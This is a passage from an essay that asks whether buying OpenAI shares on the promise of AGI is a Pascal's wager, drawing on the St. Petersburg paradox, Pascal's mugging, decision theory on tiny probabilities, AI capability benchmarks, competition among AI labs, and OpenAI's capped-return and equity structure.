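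Eisdorfer and Giaccotto explain Durand's comparison with a coin that lands heads with probability r/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate. Each tails pays the next dividend, and the first heads ends the game. If the first dividend is D and dividends grow at rate g, the expected winnings equal the share's value, D/(r − g). A buyer who discounts at 10% therefore values the share as if the company had about a 9% chance of shutting down each year.

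The value is very sensitive to g long before it becomes infinite. With a $1 dividend next year and a discount rate of 10%, the formula gives:

| Growth rate, for ever | Value of the share | Part of the value from dividends over 50 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | 1% |
| 5% | $20 | 10% |
| 8% | $50 | 40% |
| 9% | $100 | 63% |
| 9.9% | $1,000 | 96% |
| 10% | Infinite | – |

Raising the growth forecast from 8% to 9% doubles the price, and raising it again to 9.9% multiplies the new price by ten. Nobody can forecast growth that precisely, least of all for dividends more than 50 years away. Durand concluded that the problem of valuing growth stocks "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution", a line the investor Benjamin Graham quoted two months later (Graham 1957).

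Durand doubted that a company's growth could stay at or above the discount rate. The company would have to keep reinvesting ever larger sums at returns better than investors could get elsewhere, but economists expect such returns to fall to the normal level in the long run. He thought growth companies could invest only a limited amount of capital at unusually high returns, so anyone valuing them mainly has to estimate how long those returns can last. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto attribute the slowdown in growth to competition. In their model, growth drifts back towards a long-run rate, and if that rate is not too high, the share has a finite value however fast the company is growing now.

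For example, suppose a share pays a $1 dividend that grows by 50% a year for ten years and by 4% a year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the share is worth about $424. If the fast growth lasts only five years, it is worth about $88. OpenAI's revenue has recently been growing much faster than 50% a year, but this doesn't make its shares infinitely valuable. Their value depends on how long the growth lasts and how much of the revenue eventually reaches shareholders, who are currently putting cash in.

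AGI could raise growth permanently. But if it raised the return on capital across the economy, investors could earn more elsewhere, so the discount rate would rise too. And a company whose dividends grew faster than the economy for ever would eventually have to pay out more than the economy produced.

Investors paid too much for growth before the technology crash of 2000. *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000* (Székely and Richards, 2004) retells Durand's argument and concludes that investors could have avoided both the rise in prices in the late 1990s and the losses that followed by applying the paradox. This seems too strong, because prices rose even though Durand's article had been in print for more than 40 years and Graham had drawn attention to it almost immediately. A buyer in 1999 who knew that growth can't exceed the discount rate for ever could have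 seen that some prices depended on absurd assumptions, but not which companies would keep growing or when prices would fall.

### If "infinite" only means very large

A good reply is that "infinite" is shorthand, as McCormick admits, and that nobody believes the payoff from AGI is literally infinite. This solves most of the problems above. If both companies offer the same finite payoff, the one with a 50% chance of success has an expected payoff 500 million times that of the one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Tossing a coin to decide whether to invest halves the expected gain, and $1 billion buys more of the payoff than $1. The standard conditions on preferences can all be kept, so Bartha's repair is unnecessary.

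Hájek makes a similar point about Pascal. The argument becomes valid if salvation has a finite utility large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God some chance of existing. He finds it ironic that a big enough finite reward can make the wager rationally required when an infinite one can't.

But Hájek is free to make the reward as large as the argument needs, while an investor has to show that the company could actually pay it. A defender who means "very large" therefore has to estimate the odds after all. (The defender could keep naming bigger payoffs to make up for worse odds, a move known as Pascal's mugging.)

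Durand's problem still affects the finite version, since every value in his table except the last is finite. If two investors agree about everything except whether growth will be 9% or 9.9%, their prices will differ by a factor of ten.

Bernoulli's point about utility also applies to Altman's wager. Suppose someone with $100,000 can buy shares that have a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the money and otherwise become worthless. The expected return is ten times the stake, so she should put in everything if she wants to maximize expected dollars. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she should put in about $900. If the shares could return 10,000 times the money, she should still put in only about $990. The amount stays below $1,000 however large the payoff, because a person with this utility should never stake a larger share of her wealth than her probability of winning.

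## Small probabilities and whether AGI is a long shot

If a critic puts the chance of success at one in a million, a defender who has given up the infinite payoff can still claim a payoff of ten million times the stake, and can raise that figure if the critic lowers the estimate.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this pattern in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. Each of the four arrows makes the number vastly larger. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is already a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high.

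Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that follows a strict version of Occam's razor, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Adding an arrow to the number of lives takes only a few more bits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while raising the number beyond what anyone can picture. An AI that multiplied the probability by the number of lives would therefore pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he had no satisfactory rule to explain why.

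The same thing can happen with ordinary sums of money. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and promises a larger sum in return. Each time the stranger multiplies the promised sum by 1,000, the listener becomes 100 times more sceptical.

| Promised payoff | Probability that he pays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 million | $1,000 |
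| $10 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 |

The first offer isn't worth $100, and the second breaks even. The last seems to be worth 100 times what it costs, although the listener believes it least. She would avoid this result only if her probabilities fell at least as fast as the promised payoffs grew. If she thought each offer was 1,000 times less likely to pay out than the one before, the expected payoff would stay at $10.

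In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he makes a "business proposition" instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will give him back a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his 10 livres. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal sharply lowers his estimate because he doubts the man has that much money.

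The mugger then offers happiness instead of money, claiming to have magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of it. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion. This is a mistake, because it fixes the probability before the mugger has named the payoff. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would break even at an offer of 10 quadrillion happy days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected gain of nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Pascal mentions that he has doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that the offer doesn't involve any.

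A finite payoff from AGI therefore solves the problems with infinity but not the problem with small probabilities. If $1 billion bought the whole of a $100 trillion prize, the top of Gavin Baker's range, the bet would break even at odds of 1 in 100,000. If a sceptic says the odds are 1 in 10 million, the defender needs a prize of $10 quadrillion, around 80 times what the world economy produces in a year.

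At that point an investor can react as Pascal did to the offer of 20,000 livres, and doubt that anyone could pay. This doubt protects the investor less if the defender switches from profits to the good of humanity, as the mugger switched from livres to happy days. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub makes such an appeal without magic, asking for a pint on the basis of plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. Someone raising money for an AI company could make a similar appeal on behalf of trillions of people not yet born.

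A common reply is that refusing to pay might also bring about some vast benefit, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky anticipates this in his post, arguing that unless they cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by an enormous number of lives, still outweighs everything else.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative to expected value for handling tiny probabilities has its own unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

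| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | About 50% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every swap looks like a bargain, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. A theory of choice can respond in three ways:

- **Reckless:** it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large finite payoff.
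- **Timid:** it permits refusing one of the swaps, because at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitive:** it ranks each ticket above the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

If "better than" is transitive, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, a theory that isn't timid must be reckless. Starting from any sure thing, the devil can find a slightly less likely payoff that the theory ranks higher. He can repeat this until the probability is as small as he likes. By transitivity, the theory must rank the final long shot above the sure thing, which makes it reckless. The argument doesn't rely on multiplying values by probabilities, so replacing expected value with another formula doesn't avoid it.

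Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, and an investor has a practical reason to keep it. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, could pay a small fee for every swap and another to get the first ticket back. She would then have the same ticket she started with and less money. The remaining options are recklessness and timidity.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. His main example is a donor choosing between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life and spending it on speculative physics research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. His principle also covers finite payoffs, if they are large enough. Wilkinson agrees that choosing the research seems absurd, but he distrusts intuitions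 about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many saw an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one. A critic who dismisses a 1% chance of AGI may be making the same mistake.

Wilkinson's better argument is that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose the total value of the world has a ceiling. If distant galaxies are already full of happy people, the total may be close to it, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then achieve almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas make this objection to timid theories, and in Wilkinson's version, the right choice today depends on what happened in ancient Egypt.

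But Wilkinson is defending fanaticism about moral value, whereas most investors are making a prudential decision, about what is good for themselves. The usual reason for maximising expected value is that it works out well over many repetitions, and Monton objects that people live only once, and not for very long. A person who took a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 50 years would have less than a 2% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson says Monton's objection does seem like a good reason to reject fanatical choices about one's own life. He thinks the moral case is different because many people are making such decisions, and some of their gambles will succeed. So his defence might support a philanthropist who funds AGI for humanity's sake, but it does little to justify investing for one's own benefit.

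Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* uses the St. Petersburg game to show that fanatics can also be led to waste money. A fanatic thinks the game is worth more than any finite prize, so whatever she wins, she would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the swap, even though she could keep her prize for free by refusing to swap.

### Ignoring small chances or limiting utility

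In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Someone who does this has no reason to pay Pascal's mugger. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg game, suggested the same thing in a 1714 letter.

It is hard to say where the threshold should be. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks, and concludes that such odds shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. The second view seems right, because wearing a seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice and adds up to a sizeable reduction in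 risk over a lifetime, and neither is true of putting a pension into a single company.

A simple threshold also gives different answers depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes, which Beckstead and Thomas consider a fatal problem. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of becoming worth more than $10 trillion. The chance that it will be worth exactly $10,437,218,906,551 is tiny, and so is the chance of any other exact figure. An investor who ignored every outcome with a probability below one in a million would ignore all of them, and so ignore the entire 20% chance.

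Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair in which the investor ranks the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside only the two ends. A payoff counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. This keeps the 20% chance and still excludes the mugger's offer. The rule is still timid, though, because once that chance drops just below the threshold, a payoff that had counted in full is used only to break ties, however large it is.

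The other way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose an investor counts losing her savings as 0, keeping them as 1, and the best thing money could buy as no more than 1,000. Then she should never risk her savings on odds worse than one in 1,000, whatever the promised payoff. This only helps if the limit is reasonably low, because, as Kosonen notes, a very high one can still lead to choices that look fanatical.

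Logarithmic utility, which keeps a sensible investor's stake small, has no upper limit, so it doesn't rule out a mugging in principle, though it nearly does in practice. Someone with this utility who gets a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a one in 1,000 chance at a prize for half her wealth should accept only if the prize is at least about 10³⁰⁰ times everything she owns.

Kosonen calls the debate over fanaticism inconclusive, and that seems fair for moral questions. But timidity looks like the best option for an investor's own money. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to believe in a limit to the value of saving lives, because on many moral theories saving a thousand lives is a thousand times as good as saving one. It is much easier to believe in a limit to what money can do for one person.

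Reckless and timid rules differ mostly in how they treat tiny probabilities. If an investor can put 1% of her wealth into something with a 5% chance of returning 100 times the money, she should take it under a reckless rule and under any timid rule with a sensible threshold or limit. A critic therefore has to show that an investment in AGI has a tiny chance of success before calling it Pascalian.

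### Whether AGI is improbable

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that Pascal's wager fails because the probability of Pascal's particular God is minuscule and because equally unlikely gods would reward the opposite choice, not because the reward is large. He was writing about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. When its supporters said that the payoff could be a thousand extra years of life, someone would answer that this was just Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky thought this answer was itself a fallacy, because people notice a huge payoff, recognise Pascal's argument, and then assume without checking that the probability must be tiny too.

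Ozy Brennan argues similarly, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that worrying about AI risk isn't a Pascal's wager if the danger is reasonably likely. Yudkowsky has also told people who worry about extinction not to argue from small chances of large effects, because someone who says the probability can be as small as you like has stopped paying attention to the evidence. An investor who argues that AGI isn't a long shot likewise needs evidence that its probability is substantial.

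Some of the best evidence about current systems comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued, these models would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in a little under two years.

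This doesn't give a probability of AGI. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and most of METR's tasks are in software, where answers are unusually easy to check. AGI would also have to do well at work that is hard to score, such as managing people or choosing research questions. METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 3.6-month doubling time in software doesn't show how fast they are improving at other work.

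The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming this happens this century.

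These dates don't contradict METR's trend, though they are much later than a quick look at it might suggest. METR measures what models can do now on one kind of work, while the survey question is about when AI will be able to do every non-physical occupation. A single profession that AI can't do is enough to delay that date. AGI in the looser sense of matching people at most cognitive tasks is a lower bar, so it could arrive years earlier. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, about half a year before METR's report.

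The survey's dates leave out the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never. Suppose a forecaster gives it an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall probability of arrival by 2050 is then 40%. Someone much more sceptical might say 10% or 5%, which is still far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment.

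So AGI is not a long shot in the sense relevant to Pascal's wager, and the defence succeeds against the objection that the bet is Pascalian merely because the payoff is huge. That doesn't make OpenAI a good investment, partly because so much depends on when AGI arrives. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar received in 2050 is worth about ten cents today, and OpenAI's cash covers a little over two years of projected spending.

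### The chance that this stake pays

Even if AGI is likely, this investment may not be likely to pay. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, draws the same distinction in arguments about preventing an AI catastrophe. Some people say that working on AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom), the probability of such a catastrophe, is high. Thornley answers with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make it land heads in return for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

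A high probability of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet. The probability that matters is the chance that doing so changes the result, and that chance is minuscule. Thornley thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to take seriously, so he doesn't conclude that AI safety work is a mugging. He reasons that most of his readers are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

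The test gives different results for different OpenAI investors. Suppose first that someone buys $10,000 of new shares because she wants AGI to exist. Assume, generously, that covering OpenAI's projected $278 billion shortfall would raise the chance of AGI by ten percentage points, and that every dollar contributes equally. Her investment then raises the chance by about one in 280 million. If she justifies the purchase by multiplying that increase by the value of AGI to all future generations, she is reasoning much as the mugger's victim does.

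A good reply from a commenter on Thornley's post is that small contributions aren't Pascalian if enough of them add up to a substantial change. About 28 million people investing $10,000 each would cover the shortfall and produce the whole ten points, so it would be odd to tell each of them that their money made no difference worth counting. This reply works only if the total effect is real, and in Thornley's alley even a million people handing over their wallets might achieve nothing.

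An investor who just wants a profit doesn't need to affect the chance of AGI at all. A person who bets on a horse doesn't make it run faster, and the bet can still be a good one. What matters to her is how much more likely she is to receive the payoff if she holds the shares than if she doesn't. In the earlier example that was 5%, although AGI itself had a 50% chance of arriving. (Whatever AGI would give her anyway, such as cheaper medicine, doesn't count as a return on the shares.)

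A 5% chance of a payoff is low for an investment, but far too high for a Pascal's mugging. If AGI has a 50% chance of being built, an investor's chance of being paid is one in a million only if the remaining steps have a combined probability of one in 500,000. That might be true of the two people with a rented server, whose shareholders gain nothing from AGI being likely. It would be a strange estimate for OpenAI, one of the few companies training the most capable models. Critics of OpenAI's shares would have a stronger case if they argued that the shares are overpriced for a 5% chance, rather than that the bet is Pascalian.

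Another commenter on Thornley's post suggested a version closer to the AI industry. A stranger stops the chief executive of Microsoft in a dark alley and says that for $140 billion he will create God, and the chief executive will be God's boss. Even if the stranger is quite likely to create God, Microsoft's return depends on whether the chief executive can control it.

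## Whether AGI would pay OpenAI's investors

Before investing $140 billion, Microsoft's chief executive should also consider whether another developer might build AGI before OpenAI does. The wager's fourth premise, that investing in OpenAI is a way to obtain the payoff from AGI, does not account for this possibility.

### Rival gods and rival companies

Pascal's matrix omits it too, because it contains only one god. People have believed in many gods, and some religions teach that God punishes anyone who worships a different one. Denis Diderot, an eighteenth-century French philosopher, remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection. If a second god also offers an infinite reward, the two wagers tie, as the good and hopeless AI companies did. If a third god gives an infinite reward only to people who refuse to bet, refusing ties with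 them too, and the matrix no longer favours any choice.

In the wager on AGI, the column headed "AGI arrives" hides outcomes that are just as different for an investor.

| | OpenAI gets AGI far ahead of everyone | A rival gets it far ahead of everyone | Several companies get it together | AGI comes after OpenAI has run out of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy OpenAI | Very large gain | Probably a loss | Depends on competition | Loss of the stake |
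| Buy one rival | Probably a loss | Very large gain, if it is the right rival | Depends on competition | Gain, if the rival has survived |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If several companies develop AGI at about the same time, it could be enormously valuable and still earn them very little. Suppose an AI worker costs $5 an hour to run and does work that customers would pay $50 an hour for. A company with no competitors can charge almost $50 and keep about $45. If two companies sell equally good AI workers, each can win all the customers by undercutting the other, which pushes the price down towards $5. The customers then get nearly all of the $45, and neither company earns back what it spent on research.

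This assumes that each company can serve everyone who wants to buy. If chips are scarce, neither can, and the price stays higher. In a May 2025 letter to staff, Altman said OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted (OpenAI, 2025). Investors would therefore do better if AGI arrived while computing power was still scarce, but OpenAI and its rivals are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end the shortage.

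OpenAI could also run out of money before AGI arrives. According to a report in The Information, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the company's cash covers a little over two years of projected spending, and it has more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments. If AGI arrives in 2028, that cash might nearly be enough, but if it arrives in 2040, OpenAI has to become profitable long before then or persuade investors to keep funding it for more than a decade. Google, by contrast, can fund its research from its advertising profits. If OpenAI went bankrupt, whoever bought its models might still profit from AGI, but its old shareholders would not.

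### A sudden and permanent lead

Smith asked current and former OpenAI staff about the high cost of serving customers, how little of its own supply chain OpenAI owned, and commoditisation, which happens when rival products become so alike that customers choose by price. Those who dismissed his worries, saying OpenAI would reach AGI first, were counting on the outcome in the first column.

Smith thinks whether AGI would pay OpenAI's investors depends on what "AGI" means. If it means AI that is better than people at most or all reasoning tasks, he expects it to arrive at some point. If it means AI that replaces most human jobs, he finds it harder to predict, because so much depends on economics. In either case, the first company to get there wouldn't automatically win for good. That would require what Smith calls a "machine god", an autonomous superintelligence far beyond human understanding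 that appears very suddenly. It would either make corporate competition irrelevant or win it for OpenAI, perhaps by destroying the other companies or just by telling OpenAI how to beat them. In this scenario, a one-day lead would be enough to give OpenAI effective control of all the Earth's economic resources.

When Smith calls this Pascal's wager and not a business model, he is objecting more to the assumptions behind the belief than to the long odds. He says it requires a "very narrow eschatology" (a doctrine about how the world ends), with extremely strong assumptions about how AI will develop and what will follow. This is close to the many-gods objection. Pascal's wager depends on one particular god, and the case made by the people Smith spoke to depends on a superintelligence that is sudden, unbeatable, obedient to its maker and built by OpenAI. If any of these conditions fails, his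 questions about costs and competition matter again.

The essay offers only thin evidence of what people at OpenAI believe. It relies on a couple of conversations with people Smith doesn't name or quote, and he describes himself as an interested amateur in corporate strategy. He doubts that outside investors such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft or the Saudis are counting on part-ownership of a machine god, and suspects that the idea was mostly useful for recruiting ambitious engineers. The idea wasn't OpenAI's official position by then either, since the company had already stopped expecting one dominant AGI effort when it decided to drop the cap.

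The assumption about a one-day lead is a strong one. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured for software tasks, a company one day ahead has a model that can handle tasks about 0.6% longer than its rival's can. If progress sped up until that length doubled every hour, the leader's model could handle tasks about 17 million times longer. People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next, have something like this in mind. Smith replies that nothing so far suggests that godlike AI might arrive overnight.

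OpenAI doesn't currently have a clear lead either. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google was eight points behind the leader. The next day Google took first place with a model it released to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was back in first place with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had moved up to second with GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

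| Best score on the index, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Anthropic's latest score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Google's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google held first place for less than three weeks.

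OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does come first on another benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. They also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering. OpenAI is slightly ahead or slightly behind depending on the test, and neither result looks like the beginning of a permanent lead.

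These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so the explosion could still start with something a company has kept to itself. But if three companies are roughly level and a lead of one day decides everything, the winner will depend heavily on luck. An investor who believes in the machine god and backs only OpenAI should then give the company something like a one in three chance of building it, and expect to lose her stake if it doesn't.

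Smith's examples of early leaders that lost to rivals are Yahoo in the internet business and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia in smartphones. OpenAI already has such a rival in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, and the company hopes for a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it lists its shares, according to Deutscher. That would exceed OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, but several Anthropic investors reportedly think the target is unrealistic, and one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion.

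### Holding several companies, or coming second

Investors can answer the many-gods objection by buying shares in several AI companies. A jealous god punishes people who worship his rivals, but a company pays its shareholders the same whatever else they own. Google's parent company is already publicly traded, and Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public.

Suppose three companies each have a 30% chance of winning the race, only one can win, and the winner's shares return ten times the money. An investor who puts $900 into one company has a 30% chance of receiving $9,000. If she puts $300 into each instead, she has a 90% chance of receiving $3,000. The expected payout is $2,700 either way, but she is three times as likely to be paid if she spreads the money. If each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the last, as it does for most people, she should prefer to spread it.

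This is a good answer, but it defends investing in AI companies in general. Someone who accepts it has no special reason to buy OpenAI, and should decide how much of it to hold based on its price and its chances, as with any other share. Owning all three companies also doesn't help if competition between them eliminates the profits, or if another company wins. And if there is only one prize, the three companies' combined price shouldn't exceed what that prize is worth.

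Second place may also pay well. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of September 2026. A month later, OpenAI was still not first on the Intelligence Index. Customers often don't need the best model. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the index, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44 and scores four points lower. Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. OpenAI does well with customers who care about cost, because at most levels of ability on the index, no other company offers a model that is as good for less money.

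But the same comparisons show how quickly an advantage loses its value. In late October, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model on the index. Three weeks later, its GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's costs may have fallen just as fast, so this doesn't prove that its profit margins are shrinking. But it means a company can charge a high price for a given level of ability only briefly, and has to keep paying for research to have something new to sell.

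Anyone who says second place is good enough is treating OpenAI as a successful company in a competitive industry. That might justify buying the shares, but the buyer can no longer use an unlimited payoff to justify a bad price.

### The capped return

OpenAI's founders planned to keep most of the returns from investors even if the company succeeded outright. The 2019 cap limited returns to 100 times the investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only after that money had produced $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later investors to get lower multiples. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In 2021 Altman said the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple.

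If returns are capped at nine times the stake, an investor who expects to receive either the maximum or nothing needs better than a one in nine chance to come out ahead on average. With a cap of 100 times, the investor needs only better than one in 100. In 2023, the press reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI never confirmed this. At that rate, a cap of nine would have grown to about 56 in ten years, so the limit would have mattered much less to anyone willing to wait.

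Altman came closest to describing Pascal's infinite reward when he explained why OpenAI capped investors' returns. He said that if OpenAI managed to build AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to have. (A light cone here is every place and time that anything setting out from Earth today could ever reach.) The remark appears in a passage by the journalist Garrison Lovely, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Altman was explaining why investors wouldn't get a boundless payoff, so it would be misleading to quote only the first half as evidence that he promised them one.

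OpenAI also warned investors, in a box at the start of its investment documents, that they could lose everything they put in, that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that it could spend all of its cash flow on research. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

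Warnings in investment documents usually list every possible disaster, because lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits. This one is unusual because it covers both columns of the original matrix. The investor may lose her stake if AGI doesn't arrive, and the money she wins may not be worth much if it does. OpenAI also said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if that reduced or eliminated investors' payouts.

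Matt Levine turned this into a story, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in part on his blog. In it, OpenAI builds a well-behaved superintelligence, and its non-profit board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to this. OpenAI then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs Microsoft's products any more, and capitalism ends.

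In this story every step of the wager succeeds. OpenAI builds AGI, and the investors receive the largest sum their contracts allow. They are still unhappy, partly because someone else has the superintelligence and partly because they can't do much with the money.

The cap did not last, because investors wanted more. OpenAI (2024) says the company guessed in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and that by 2020 it had to show it could earn revenue before AGI to raise more money. It wrote that at the scale it needed by the end of 2024, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". These demands are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors were making Pascal's bet, because someone who is indifferent to probabilities when the prize is so large has no need to see revenue first.

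The removal of the cap in October 2025 mattered most in the scenario the wager is about. Lovely applies the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, in which AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world, and arrives at a value of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, or under $309 billion, and most of the rest would have gone to the non-profit. With the 27% of ordinary stock it got in the restructuring, Microsoft's share would be about $8.3 trillion before any dilution. (Chan Loui puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its investment. On the $13 billion or so that it had invested, that would be $1.3 trillion, about 4% of the total, so Lovely must be assuming a lower cap. The restructuring helped Microsoft enormously in either case.)

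### Owners, dilution and governments

Shareholders' returns are no longer capped, but outside shareholders don't control the company. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27%, the OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors about 47%. The Foundation can replace the directors at any time, and as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI has to consider people other than its shareholders. If the directors decided to spend the profits from AGI on free medicine or more computers, an outside shareholder could complain, sell her shares or wait.

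Her share of the company also shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new stock. By late 2026 the Foundation's stake had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23%, so someone who owned 1% in October 2025 and bought nothing more would have had about 0.86%. If that pace continued for ten years, she would own around 0.23%, and OpenAI would have to be worth more than four times as much for her stake to keep its value. She wouldn't necessarily lose money, since new shares bring in cash that may make the company more valuable. But how much ownership she gives up depends heavily on the price of those shares. If OpenAI covered its projected $278 billion shortfall by selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, existing owners would give up about 18% of the company. At half that valuation they would give up about 31%.

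The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive shares later on agreed terms. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity", with more shares the higher the price. OpenAI doesn't say how many. The share price has already roughly doubled since the restructuring, so for someone who bought at the November 2026 valuation, a four- to fivefold rise would reach the threshold. The warrant limits investors' returns much less than the old cap did, but it would still dilute other shareholders in the scenario that the wager relies on.

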